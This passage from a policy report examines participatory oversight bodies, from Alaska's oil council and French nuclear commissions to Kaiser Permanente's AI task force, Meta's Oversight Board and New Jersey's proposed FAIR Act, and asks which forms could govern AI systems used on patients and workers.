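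Alyeska pays for almost all of this. According to PWSRCAC's *Year in Review*, the contract began at $2 million a year and is now worth about $4.37 million. US prices have more than doubled since 1990, so the budget has grown little if at all in real terms. The contract denies Alyeska "any degree of control" over how the council operates, but the two sides renegotiate the funding every three years, which could make the council cautious.

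As a fallback, the law contains a detailed scheme for a citizens' council. It takes effect if Alyeska stops funding the existing council, or if the federal government does not certify in a given year that the council is broadly representative. Under the scheme, the companies' spill plans, which they need to operate, would stay approved only while they funded a council. One weakness is that the Coast Guard, which handles the certification, is among the agencies whose work the council watches.

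The council can only advise, and the law bars it from suing anyone except over contracts. Its staff evaluate spill drills and have tested mussels and sediment near the terminal since 1993, but its access to information still depends partly on goodwill. After a fire near a large storage tank in August 2023, the council asked Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report but had not received it by November 2025.

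The money does buy expertise. PWSRCAC's *Budget Status Report*, for example, lists $34,000 for a review of the terminal's protection against corrosion. In 2023, after current and former Alyeska employees brought it concerns, the council published a study that found unacceptable safety risks at the terminal. Alyeska responded with internal reviews and an outside audit, and began to improve its training and records. It also planned a programme to reduce human error but later deferred it, citing a lack of staff and resources. Alaska's two senators asked Congress's audit office to examine government oversight of the terminal, but the auditors mainly recommended that the agencies review themselves, which disappointed the council.

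Another dispute shows how slowly advice can work. An asphalt liner under the terminal's storage tanks is supposed to contain a spill, so the state lets Alyeska plan for less clean-up equipment. When workers have dug down to inspect the liner, they have found holes or cracks about 20 per cent of the time. The council has been raising the problem for two decades. In February 2025 the state gave Alyeska until July 2026 to start inspecting the liner and until November 2028 to finish.

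The council also helped shape the system of tugs that escort loaded tankers out of the sound. It sat with the companies, the state and the Coast Guard on a group that commissioned an engineering study of how to tow a disabled tanker, according to the Federal Register (1995). A history the council commissioned from Nuka Research (2017) describes the escort system as the product of several collaborative efforts, so it is hard to say which improvements would have happened without the council.

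Working so closely with industry also has a drawback. In the 1990s the council joined shipping companies and regulators in steering a large study of the risks of moving oil through the sound. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged the result to be more a mutually agreed analysis than an independent one, and criticised its reliance on proprietary data that outsiders could not check. Shaping the study together made all sides more likely to accept it but did not ensure that its numbers were right.

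No spill on the scale of the Exxon Valdez has happened in the sound since 1989, which is weaker evidence for the council than it looks. Tankers had carried oil from Valdez for about 12 years before the disaster. At a rate of one such spill every 12 years, the chance of none in the next 37 years would be

e^(−37/12) ≈ 5%

However, oil shipments since 1989 have averaged about half their earlier level. If the risk fell in proportion, the chance of no spill rises to about one in five, even if each voyage was no safer. A rate based on a single spill is also very uncertain. If voyages did become safer, double hulls, escort tugs and stricter spill plans could explain the improvement, since they all arrived in the same period. The council's contribution to particular studies and repairs is much better documented than its effect on spills.

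### France's nuclear commissions

France has about 35 local information commissions, one for most of its major nuclear sites. The government began encouraging them in 1981, and a 2006 law gave them a firm legal basis. Local elected politicians hold at least half the seats. Environmental groups, trade unions, and a combined group of experts and business representatives each hold at least a tenth. The plant operator and the nuclear regulator attend but do not vote.

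A commission can ask the operator for information, hire its own experts and pay for measurements around the site. The Fessenheim commission, near the German border, used independent specialists to examine the plant's ten-yearly safety review. Few commissions can afford to do this often. The regulator has given all of them together roughly €1 million a year, less than a quarter of what the Alaskan council receives. The 2006 law allowed for them to receive a share of the tax on nuclear plants, but successive governments did not put this into effect.

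Published accounts of the commissions are mostly descriptive and report large differences in staff and activity between sites. Nobody appears to have tested whether a more active commission makes a plant safer. Serious accidents are so rare that such a study would need another measure, such as how quickly operators correct faults that inspectors find.

When politicians hold half the seats, voters have elected half the commission. But those politicians may depend on the plant for local jobs and tax revenue, so a hospital that is its town's only large employer should be wary of copying this arrangement.

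### The outsider on a research ethics board

Research ethics boards have far more power than either of these bodies. In the United States, a board must approve most federally funded research on people before it starts. The board can demand changes or suspend a study, and the university or hospital cannot overrule a refusal. An AI committee with this authority could prevent an update to the ranking software from being used on patients until the committee was satisfied with it.

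The membership is much weaker. Federal rules require at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution and one who is not a scientist. The same person can fill both roles. A non-scientist has to be present for a vote at a full meeting, but the outsider does not. The institution also chooses its own outsider, usually from volunteers or people a member already knows.

Lidz and colleagues recorded board meetings at major American medical centres and reported in 2012 that community members played a smaller part in the reviews than other members. Quiet members can still change a decision, for instance by asking what a consent form means, but one outsider among a dozen professionals needs unusual confidence to speak up.

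There is little evidence on whether the boards protect people. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that federal agencies inspected relatively few boards and had not worked out how to measure the boards' effectiveness. Nearly all the research that needs a board has one, so there is no obvious comparison group. Researchers could compare boards that have one outsider with boards that have several, but a hospital that appoints several probably differs in other ways too.

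An AI committee could combine the Alaskan council's independent members and funding with the decision-making power of ethics boards. The council has no power to decide, and ethics boards have hardly any independent members. No study shows how such a combination would perform.

### What a law could require

Existing laws on AI and data mostly encourage operators to consult affected groups without obliging them to listen. Under Europe's data protection law, organisations are supposed to seek people's views when they assess high-risk uses of data, but official guidance suggests that a survey may be enough. The EU's AI Act encourages but does not require hospitals and agencies to involve representatives of affected groups when they assess a system's effect on rights. Kaminski and Malgieri found no law that makes a company or agency adopt such groups' recommendations or that pays for the groups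 to take part.

They suggest several ways to make the duty stronger. The mildest is to make operators explain why they consulted nobody and report when they go ahead despite an objection. A regulator could then look more closely at any system that draws a certain number of objections. The strongest is a veto. They also want affected groups to have neutral experts and a say in general policy, so that the same few volunteers don't have to argue about each system separately.

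Their most original proposal is a group right to contest. Many laws already let a person challenge an automated decision about them. A group right would let one challenge reopen the decisions for everyone in the same position, and many challenges could trigger a new risk assessment or even a recall. At the hospital, a patients' organisation might show that the software had ranked people with one rare disease too low. The hospital would then have to recheck every patient on the list with that disease, including those who had never complained.

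This would help scattered people more than a seat on a committee would, because they wouldn't need to know one another. But somebody still has to spot the pattern, and patients who don't know about the ranking can't contest it. Kaminski and Malgieri accept that a lack of challenges doesn't show a system is harmless. They also concede that stronger rights could overload small companies and give the best-funded groups more influence. Nobody has tested these legal proposals, and a requirement to explain ignored objections seems the safest to try first because it would add little burden.

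### Who took part in AI projects so far

Past participation in AI projects gives some reason for pessimism. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 projects and found, as noted earlier, that most consulted people only on narrow details. All 80 let participants influence parts of the user interface, such as how the system explained its answers.

| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
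|---|---|
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope or purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, its goals or its thresholds | 8 |
| Community members were involved from start to finish | 3 |
| Participants could decide against using AI | 0 |

Most projects also met their participants only once. In interviews, researchers blamed short deadlines, limited money and managers' priorities. One said that "participatory" could mean two hours, but that this was better than nothing. That may be true when designing a screen layout, but two hours is a weak basis for a hospital to tell its patients that their representatives approved the software.

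The review covers published research projects, so it doesn't show how companies and agencies behave outside them. A newer catalogue, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), includes only projects that document a way for people to influence decisions, so it can't show how common such influence is. Its results look more encouraging, with people taking part in defining the problem in 85 of its 131 projects and in governance in 72. Even in this selected group, people took part in developing the model in only nine projects.

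Patients can be among those left out. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, studied how 37 AI projects recruited participants. The projects' researchers usually did the recruiting themselves, and they tended to recruit a system's users or the people who labelled its data. Some projects left out groups that were hard to engage and only indirectly connected to the system, such as patients when the tool was for healthcare workers. The hospital's ranking software is such a tool, because specialists use it to make decisions that affect patients.

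*The Right to AI* (2025) describes a project in which patients worked with clinicians and ethicists to look for bias in diagnostic tools. It credits the project with improving accountability despite limited resources, but notes that researchers still dispute whether such projects shift any power.

### Don't elected governments already do this?

Some people object to all such bodies on democratic grounds. Voters choose the government that sets the rules for hospitals, welfare agencies and police, and a committee of a dozen people whom hardly anyone voted for has a much weaker claim to speak for the public. Its seats are also likely to go to groups that have an office and time for meetings. A well-run charity for one disease could shift the ranking in its own members' favour without other patients ever knowing they had lost out.

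The objection is strong when a committee would have the final say on public priorities. People whom voters can remove should decide whether the sickest patients or those who have waited longest go first.

The argument that elected governments already represent affected people is weaker against a committee that checks how one system works in practice. Elections are mostly decided by issues such as taxes and wages, and ministers are unlikely to notice that an update has lowered the priority of one clinic's patients. The government is often also the operator. A welfare agency that wrongly accuses claimants of fraud answers to the ministers who wanted less fraud, and claimants are a small and sometimes unpopular minority. Children and many migrants cannot vote.

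Elected bodies can also use what a committee finds. Congress gave the Alaskan council its legal backing, and Alaska's senators acted on the council's safety study. Organised groups already lobby governments in private, so a committee that publishes its minutes and its members' names may make their influence easier to see, though it would not remove it. Term limits and some randomly chosen members would help, as would a rule that anyone who recommends moving one group up the list must state which patients would wait longer.

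## What existing AI oversight bodies have done

A few AI oversight bodies have changed decisions about a system, but there is hardly any evidence that these changes reduced harm to people. Five factors help explain why: what the body can see, what it can stop, what expertise it has, who chose its members and who enforces its rights. Most of these bodies can only advise, and they often depend on the system's operator for information.

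The oversight body most like a joint safety committee is a task force that Kaiser Permanente and a group of its unions agreed to form in 2025. It is one of the newest, and no results are public yet.

### Kaiser Permanente's task force

Kaiser is a non-profit company that insures and treats patients. It has 12.9 million members and more than 240,000 employees, of whom the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000. Kaiser and its unions have run a formal partnership since 1997. The partnership includes protection against layoffs and more than 3,500 "unit-based teams", in which managers and frontline staff meet regularly to improve how their department works.

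*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) is the best account of the AI negotiations. Seventeen people from each side met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days at a time, while the researchers took notes. Kochan had earlier presented ideas to both sides about involving workers in AI, and both sides could comment on a draft of the report. These ties may explain some of the report's enthusiastic tone, but it also openly describes what the agreement lacks.

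*AI and Technology* (2025), an agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, provides for a task force of five labour and five management members. The task force can discuss any planned technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regions, and other large projects if both sides agree. It can also bring in outside experts and make recommendations. Kaiser does not have to follow a recommendation or explain why it rejected one, and the task force cannot delay or stop a system. This is a weak form of workplace consultation, because the agreement lists sharing information as an aim but does not specify which documents Kaiser must produce.

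The unions' five members should be senior leaders, but the agreement does not say how the unions choose them. Patients have no seats, and neither does the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a separate group whose members will use many of the same systems. The negotiators discussed whether to involve the Coalition but did not decide.

The unit-based teams are meant to report problems that ten senior people cannot see. Under the agreement, team members will learn to spot problems that technology might solve, and Kaiser will improve the database that tracks their projects so that good ideas can spread between clinics. For example, a team might suggest software that drafts referral letters.

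This makes the teams more a source of ideas than a check on systems already in use, although their members would be the first to notice a tool making mistakes. It is also unclear how their concerns would reach the task force. Someone has to sort the suggestions, because there are 3,500 teams and ten task force members. The negotiators considered using regional partnership councils as a link, but found that the councils were already overloaded and worked differently from place to place. Kochan and colleagues think such a link is essential to keep staff interested.

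### When workers join

The hardest argument in the negotiations was over when workers should become involved. UFCW 324 (2025), one of the Alliance's unions, wanted a central role for labour "from the very beginning". To the union negotiators, this meant while Kaiser was still deciding which problem to solve. Management agreed that early involvement could help, but in some cases thought workers could not realistically be involved until a rollout was being planned.

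If the hospital in the earlier examples involved its nurses at the start, they could ask whether it needed ranking software at all or would do better to hire someone to phone waiting patients. If it waited until it was planning the rollout, the software would already be on its way, and the nurses would mostly be limited to discussing training and timetables.

Management was cautious because contracts with suppliers can be confidential, choosing a product takes technical knowledge, and busy union representatives might slow things down. Kaiser's regions and departments also make many of their own purchases. One manager pointed out that ideas and pilots start in so many places that a promise to involve workers at "inception" would be hard to keep and could lead to many grievances. The unions replied that late involvement caused the delays management wanted to avoid, and described tools that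 Kaiser had bought or introduced before workers could comment.

The final wording favours management. It provides for employee input during the life of a technology, "which may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution. The task force's duties are clearest on training and communication and vaguest on the early decisions the unions cared about most.

Management was right that "inception" is hard to define. A better trigger would be an event that leaves a record, such as a funding request or the start of talks with a supplier. Both sides could then check whether Kaiser had told the task force in time, and staff could still try out ideas without notifying anyone.

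The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools Kaiser already used. Managers replied that making one might not be feasible. Kaiser's decentralised purchasing may be part of the reason, and few of the managers present chose technology themselves. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reports that Kaiser also declined to give journalists a list. New York City's task force lacked such a list too, and Kaiser's would start without one.

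Managers and unions also disagreed about whether staff could override an AI recommendation. Managers argued that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions. The unions, which also represent many unlicensed staff, wanted those workers' judgement protected too. They compromised by agreeing that AI should complement professional practice "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". UFCW 324 described this to its members as strong language, but "as appropriate" leaves plenty of room for argument.

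### Monitoring tools

The agreement's firmest promise is that Kaiser must inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI technology that monitors employees' productivity or performance. Kaiser does not need the union's consent, and the clause sets no minimum notice period.

Unions must bring any dispute over this promise under their local contracts and cannot use the national dispute procedure, even if Kaiser introduces the same tool everywhere. Unions in Oregon and California might therefore have to bring separate cases about identical software, and could get different answers.

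This limit also has an advantage, because a local contract can be easier to enforce. OFNHP (2026), a union of health professionals in Oregon, told its members that they can file grievances over terms in their local contracts, such as pay and working conditions. It said the wider commitment to workers' voice in AI was in a new national document, the Partnership Addendum. UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements* (2026) likewise puts partnership structures and unit-based teams in the addendum. Kochan and colleagues, however, report that the parties attached the AI agreement to each local contract. If the unions' version is right, workers may be able to file a grievance if Kaiser does not disclose a monitoring tool, but probably not if a task force never meets.

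The addendum may also change soon. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), an unsigned draft from March, set the addendum's initial term to end on 31 December 2026, the same day that talks on how to rebuild the partnership were due to finish. Without a new end date, the addendum would stay in force as long as the underlying partnership agreement. But the two sides could redesign the task force before it has had time to do much.

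### Results so far

The AI terms survived a bitter pay dispute that included two large strikes. Union members had ratified 52 local agreements by 16 April 2026, according to *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026). Kaiser and the Alliance had promised to set up the task force within 120 days of ratification, so by mid-August at the latest.

In July, Kochan and colleagues still listed the launch as a next step. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, published in September, describes the task force as having already set strategy, but the article is a summary of the July report. The task force may have met privately, but no public source appears to show that it has met or that Kaiser has changed a decision because of it. The most convincing early result would be Kaiser following a recommendation that required extra time or money.

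The California Nurses Association, which is outside the Alliance, represents about 25,000 Kaiser nurses, including 1,000 in call centres. In summer 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice on calls with patients. Nurses petitioned against it, and the test ended that November. Kaiser may have stopped because of the petition, or because the tool worked badly. One nurse told The Markup that it graded calls wrongly "all the time". Managers told the union they might bring the tool back.

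The Markup reports that the same union stopped a pilot that would have replaced the nurses who sit with confused patients with cameras. The union changed a decision, but nobody has published figures on whether the patients were safer. Its contract entitles it to notice of new technology, but the union says the notice sometimes never comes. It therefore asks members to report any new system they see, which evidently makes the right to notice more effective, and the Coalition runs a similar campaign.

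Not all of Kaiser's disputes over AI have ended in agreement. In June, Sims and Smith (2026) told mental health staff in *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* that their union had rejected the company's proposal on AI. On the evidence so far, pressure from organised staff has worked better at Kaiser than joint discussion, though joint discussion has barely begun.

### What union members report

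Some other American union contracts include a promise of notice like Kaiser's. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. About 38 per cent said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, and another 42 per cent did not know whether it had any. The most common provision, reported by 23 per cent of members, required employers to notify workers before introducing new tools.

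Members who reported a provision also agreed more strongly that they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology in their job. Their agreement was 1.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Appendix*. The gap was 0.75 points after adjustment for workers' backgrounds, industries and unions.

That is a big difference on a five-point scale, but Hertel-Fernandez warns that it does not show cause and effect. A strong union may both win better contract terms and give its members more influence in other ways. Causation could also run the other way, if workers who already have a say are the ones who push for a provision.

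The survey also relied on what members believed about their contracts, and nobody checked the contracts themselves. If 42 per cent did not know what theirs contained, only about 950 members could answer the question. Yet the comparison used 1,466 people, so it must have counted roughly 500 or more unsure members as having no provision. Part of the gap may therefore reflect whether members follow their union's work.

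Feeling heard is also different from having influence. Notice of new tools was associated with a stronger sense of input, but limits on what data an employer may collect were not, even though these arguably restrain the employer more. Perhaps workers notice being told about a tool but not the absence of data collection.

The answers on timing are also odd. About 51 per cent of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a provision, compared with 36 per cent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. Only 158 people had the older contracts, and some may have been thinking of long-standing clauses on cameras or call recording. Researchers could get stronger evidence by reading the contracts and following the same workplaces before and after a new clause takes effect.

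### Four public bodies

Public bodies publish more of their work than company task forces do, so it is easier to see what happened to their advice. None of the four bodies in the table can stop a system on its own.

| Body | What it sees | Members and expertise | Who chooses them | Who can act on its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission | Proposed rules for each surveillance tool, an impact report and yearly reports on its use | Nine volunteers, with places for people experienced in law, policing, auditing and computing | The mayor and each council member nominate one | The city council, which must approve each tool |
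| West Midlands Police's data ethics committee | Projects that the force submits | Volunteers with knowledge of law, ethics, data science and policing | The force and the elected police commissioner | The chief constable |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Plans that the city presents | Benefit recipients and their advocates | The city sets the rules, as Dutch welfare law requires | The city government |
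| EU AI Act Advisory Forum | Questions from the European Commission and national governments | Companies, start-ups, academics and non-profit groups | The Commission | The Commission and national governments |

The commission in Oakland, California, has the strongest legal backing of the four. Since 2018, the city's police and other departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology, and the commission reviews each proposal first. Residents can sue if the city breaks the rules. The commission supported a ban on the city's use of facial recognition, which the council adopted in 2019, and a later ban on software that predicts crime.

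These decisions changed, but the change cannot be credited entirely to the commission. San Francisco had banned facial recognition two months before Oakland did, and Oakland's council might have followed without any advice. The effect on residents is even harder to establish. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had got round the city's ban by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A ban therefore does not prove that police have stopped using the technology.

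San Diego has a similar board, but the procedure does little to guarantee that the city will follow its advice. In 2023 the board recommended against a network of streetlight cameras and number-plate readers, and the city council approved the network that August. Elected politicians are entitled to disagree with an advisory board, and this one at least made them do so in public.

West Midlands Police, one of England's largest forces, has had an ethics committee since 2019. The committee publishes its minutes, so outsiders can see what it advised. Its best-known case concerned a model meant to predict who would commit serious gun or knife violence. The developers found a coding error that had made the model look far more accurate than it was. In 2020 the committee opposed continuing with the model in that form, and the police never used it operationally.

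The committee's advice clearly coincided with the end of the project. However, the developers had found the error themselves, and a model that is wrong most of the time might have failed even without an ethics committee. The committee probably made it harder to continue quietly with a patched version.

Reviewing projects one at a time also misses ordinary office software. In January 2026 the force's chief constable admitted that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had produced a false claim in a police report. The report, which supported a ban on visiting fans at a football match, cited an earlier match that had never taken place. No committee could review every answer an assistant gives officers, but it could review the rules on which tools officers may use and who checks the results.

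### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam planned to use a model called Smart Check to score welfare applications and pick out those that officials should investigate further. The city hoped it would be fairer than caseworkers and lead to fewer needless investigations. The Participation Council opposed the plan, but the city piloted the model on real applications in 2023.

A joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the results in 2025. An early version of the model had wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. Developers adjusted it to correct this, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also did no better than the caseworkers it was meant to improve on, and the city abandoned it.

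The Participation Council was right to be worried, but the pilot was stopped because of its results, not the council's objection. Some applicants may have faced an unnecessary investigation in the meantime. The council's opposition may have made officials more willing to end the pilot once they saw the results, though nobody can measure that.

The city also deserves some credit for running a limited trial, looking for bias and stopping when it found some. Without the trial, nobody would have known that the correction had moved the bias to other groups.

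### The EU's Advisory Forum

The EU AI Act's Advisory Forum gives companies, researchers and civil society a formal way to advise on how the Act should work, but it does not examine individual systems. The European Commission created it in June 2026, nine months after applications closed, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by ECNL, a European organisation that supports civil society groups.

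During the delay, the Commission worked on guidelines for high-risk systems and the EU negotiated amendments to the Act, both without the Forum's advice. Kaiser's dispute over inception involved the same problem on a smaller scale.

Of the Forum's 174 members, 36 (about 21 per cent) represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL, which has a seat on the Forum and campaigns for civil society to have more influence, considers this too few to balance business interests. Civil society's influence will depend largely on voting and on who sits in the working groups, since 174 people cannot draft advice together. In July the Forum still had no rules of procedure or co-chairs, and it is not known to have changed any decision.

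### Google and Axon

Company boards differ from the bodies above because the company usually writes the rules, picks the members and can close the board. In March 2019, for example, Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of its AI. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it and before it had met.

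The council changed nothing about Google's AI. The employees did change a decision, though only the decision to have a council with those members.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up a more serious board in 2018. It included outside experts on policing, civil liberties and technology, and Axon showed them products before launch. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. This is one of the clearest cases of an oversight board changing a company's product, although Axon also doubted that the technology was accurate enough.

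In 2022, a majority of the board voted against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

The resignations drew attention that the board's vote had not, but members can resign only once. After they left, the board could no longer monitor the concessions it had won. Axon's 2019 restraint on facial recognition lasted about six years, until police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with the technology in December 2025.

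### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger protection. It reviews Meta's decisions, made largely with automated systems, to remove or leave up content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta put $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022 into a trust that funds the board, and it cannot take the money back. The company chose the first co-chairs and helped them pick the first members, but the board now selects new members itself. Members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. Users can appeal to the board but have no seats on it, so it is not a joint committee.

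Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's wider recommendations, but must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

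No outside court or regulator enforces the Oversight Board's rulings. Meta obeys them because it promised to, and because breaking a public promise would embarrass it. Meta must answer the board's questions in each case, but does not always answer them fully.

Advice has nevertheless changed at least one automated system. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, which the rules allowed in that context. The Oversight Board recommended better detection of text in such images. Meta made changes and later reported that, in one 30-day period in 2023, the changes had sent about 3,500 more posts to human reviewers that the software would previously have removed automatically. The figure is self-reported and does not show how many of those posts the reviewers allowed. It is still better evidence than most AI oversight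 bodies can offer, because it measures a change in what the system did.

The board reaches very few people directly. In 2023 it received around 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, or about one for every 8,000 appeals. Its influence on everyone else depends on its recommendations, which Meta is free to reject.

Meta can also change the rules the board applies. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the board criticised the company for making the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. The board could still order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but it could not make the company reinstate the old rules.

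## Which proposed AI bodies could work, and where

A joint committee is most likely to work at an organisation that uses an AI system on people it deals with regularly, such as a hospital or a large employer. It is less suited to the developer of a model with thousands of customers, and it can do very little about dangers that arise before anyone uses the model. None of the main current proposals contains everything a hospital's committee would need. The plan that gives committees the most power has only limited ways to enforce their decisions. A New Jersey bill has strong penalties but does not appear to create a committee.

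### What carries over from the factory

A factory safety committee has several advantages. A single employer is responsible for the site, managers and workers are both there every day, and many hazards are visible. The two sides deal with each other for years, and an inspector can step in if they can't agree.

Some AI systems also involve repeated dealings between the people who run them and the people they affect. A manager who promises nurses to fix a shift-planning tool and then forgets has to face them again next month. But an employer may never again contact a job applicant rejected by its screening software, so it loses little by ignoring the applicant's complaint.

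A shared site lets hospital staff compare notes, but it doesn't help patients. Having visible hazards is the condition that AI is least likely to meet. Anyone can spot a whole clinic missing from the morning list, but not a slightly lower priority for one group of patients. A committee can partly make up for this if it has a right to data and outside testers.

AI systems often lack a single responsible operator. The hospital and the developer each control part of what the ranking software does, and the developer may rent a general-purpose model from a third company. If that company changes its model, the ranking may shift even though neither the hospital nor the developer has changed anything. A law could make the hospital answer to its committee for the whole system and leave it to recover any losses from its suppliers. The hospital would then have a strong reason to write contracts that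 require suppliers to notify it of changes to the system.

Hospitals and workplaces already have inspectors, but few can judge software. Governments could hire and train people who can. The workplace evidence suggests that committees achieve little without some outside enforcement.

Warehouse software that assigns shifts therefore closely resembles a factory hazard, but a public chatbot does not, because its users are strangers and may have no employer or public agency in common.

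### Three places to put a committee

| Place | What the committee can see | What it can influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, such as one hospital | The daily list, local errors and how staff use the software | Whether and how the hospital uses it | Too few cases to detect small changes, and no control over the model |
| Industry or region, such as all hospitals in a state | Pooled figures from many sites | Contract terms, definitions and minimum standards | Distance from the wards, and slow decisions |
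| Developer | Tests, incidents and planned changes for every customer | The model itself | A few members cannot speak for everyone it affects |

A company that deploys AI is the best place to start a joint committee because it most resembles a factory. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that legal minimum standards and collective bargaining encourage firms to use AI in ways that build on their staff's skills, and uses the German company Deutsche Telekom as a case study. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens, and German works councils have rights that most American staff lack.

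A regional body could pool hospitals' figures, employ shared technical staff, and negotiate the same contract terms for a large hospital and a three-room clinic, which single hospitals cannot do.

A committee at the developer would have the most influence over the model but would struggle to use it well. Suppose 5,000 hospitals and clinics use the ranking software, and each one's committee sends the developer's committee a report every month. Spending one minute on each report would take 83 hours a month. Full-time staff would have to sort the reports first, and if they worked for the developer, the developer would largely control what members saw. It would be simpler to require the developer to answer local committees and to warn every customer when any committee reports a serious fault.

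In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) opposes letting AI companies regulate themselves and calls for public oversight that includes workers and civil society. For widely used models, these groups would probably have more influence at a regulator than on a board the company could close.

### Bargaining and industry boards

Some American states already have industry boards of workers, employers and government representatives. OnLabor's *Building Worker Power in a Precarious Federal Landscape* gives California's Fast Food Council and Minnesota's board for nursing homes as examples. *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards*, from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes boards that would set binding pay floors and oversee technology across an occupation, such as hospital nursing assistants.

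The main obstacle is federal preemption. Courts interpret the National Labor Relations Act as preventing states from creating their own systems of private-sector bargaining. OnLabor's *Labor Day 2.0* notes that state boards therefore often have only advisory roles or limited powers over wages.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, argues for both industry boards and industry-wide bargaining. It calls on Congress to lift preemption for multi-employer bargaining over AI. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026), at Harvard Law School, has drafted a model state law for an industry board with broad powers, partly because, in its view, bargaining with one employer at a time copes badly with industry-wide changes such as AI.

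The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published at the end of the same month, puts more weight on ordinary unions. It argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against job losses. It supports the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to organise and bargain. The institute's earlier *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* also asks Congress to consider clarifying workers' right to bargain about AI.

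Bargaining can produce a binding contract, which is stronger than a right to give advice. But neither lifting preemption nor passing the PRO Act would alone entitle anyone to see test results or stop a system. Unions would have to negotiate for those rights. A contract may also last for years while the software changes every month, so someone has to apply it between negotiations, and a joint committee is suited to that.

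Coverage is another difficulty. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* notes that union membership is especially low in the industries most exposed to AI, even by the low standards of the American private sector. Industry-wide bargaining could help because its standards apply to every workplace in the industry, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains. Hospital patients would still have no say. A nurses' union may share their interest in a safe ranking, but its first duty is to its members.

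### New Jersey's FAIR Act

New Jersey's Fair AI Regulations at Work Act would create the most detailed enforceable rights of these proposals. Legislators introduced the bill in May 2026, and it was still in committee in late September, according to *Not Fired by a Robot* (Gelman, 2026), a section-by-section review by a workers' compensation lawyer.

Before using AI to monitor staff or make employment decisions, an employer would have to get an independent impact assessment and file it in a public registry. Workers and their union would get 60 days' written notice. Workers could see the data behind a decision and appeal to a trained person with authority to override the system. Public employers would also have to bargain over any use of AI likely to reduce employment.

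The penalties are large enough to matter. A first knowing and wilful violation would cost $1,000 to $5,000 for each affected employee, or $300,000 to $1.5 million for a hospital with 300 affected nurses. By comparison, Germany's maximum fine for withholding information from a works council is €10,000. Workers could also sue, including on behalf of others in the same position. The company that supplied the system would share liability with the employer, which would partly solve the problem of divided responsibility.

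Gelman's account mentions no joint committee and no power for workers to stop a system. The union campaign site FAIR Act NJ promises workers and unions "a path" to challenge automated systems, but an individual appeal deals with one decision. If 40 nurses win appeals against the same faulty shift-planning tool, someone has to notice the pattern. A union could do this, but a workplace without one would need another body, such as an elected committee that receives a summary of all appeals.

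Most of the bill would not apply to the hospital's ranking software, which makes decisions about patients, but the rules on work quotas might. Under those rules, the hospital could not penalise a specialist for missing a target it had not disclosed, or set targets likely to contribute significantly to harming staff. The bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in January 2027, staff would not have these rights until mid-2028.

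### Advice to governments

Canada's federal AI and Labour Advisory Council first met in autumn 2026. It includes representatives of 12 unions, two members of the government and a senator, according to CUPE, the country's main public-sector union. CUPE lists no employers or developers, so the council is not a joint committee. It advises the government on policy and does not oversee particular systems.

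At the meeting, CUPE asked for stronger workplace rules that would require employers to notify and consult unions before introducing AI, and to negotiate if the system will affect jobs or working conditions. These rules would help a local committee more than a seat on the national council would, but Parliament would have to enact them.

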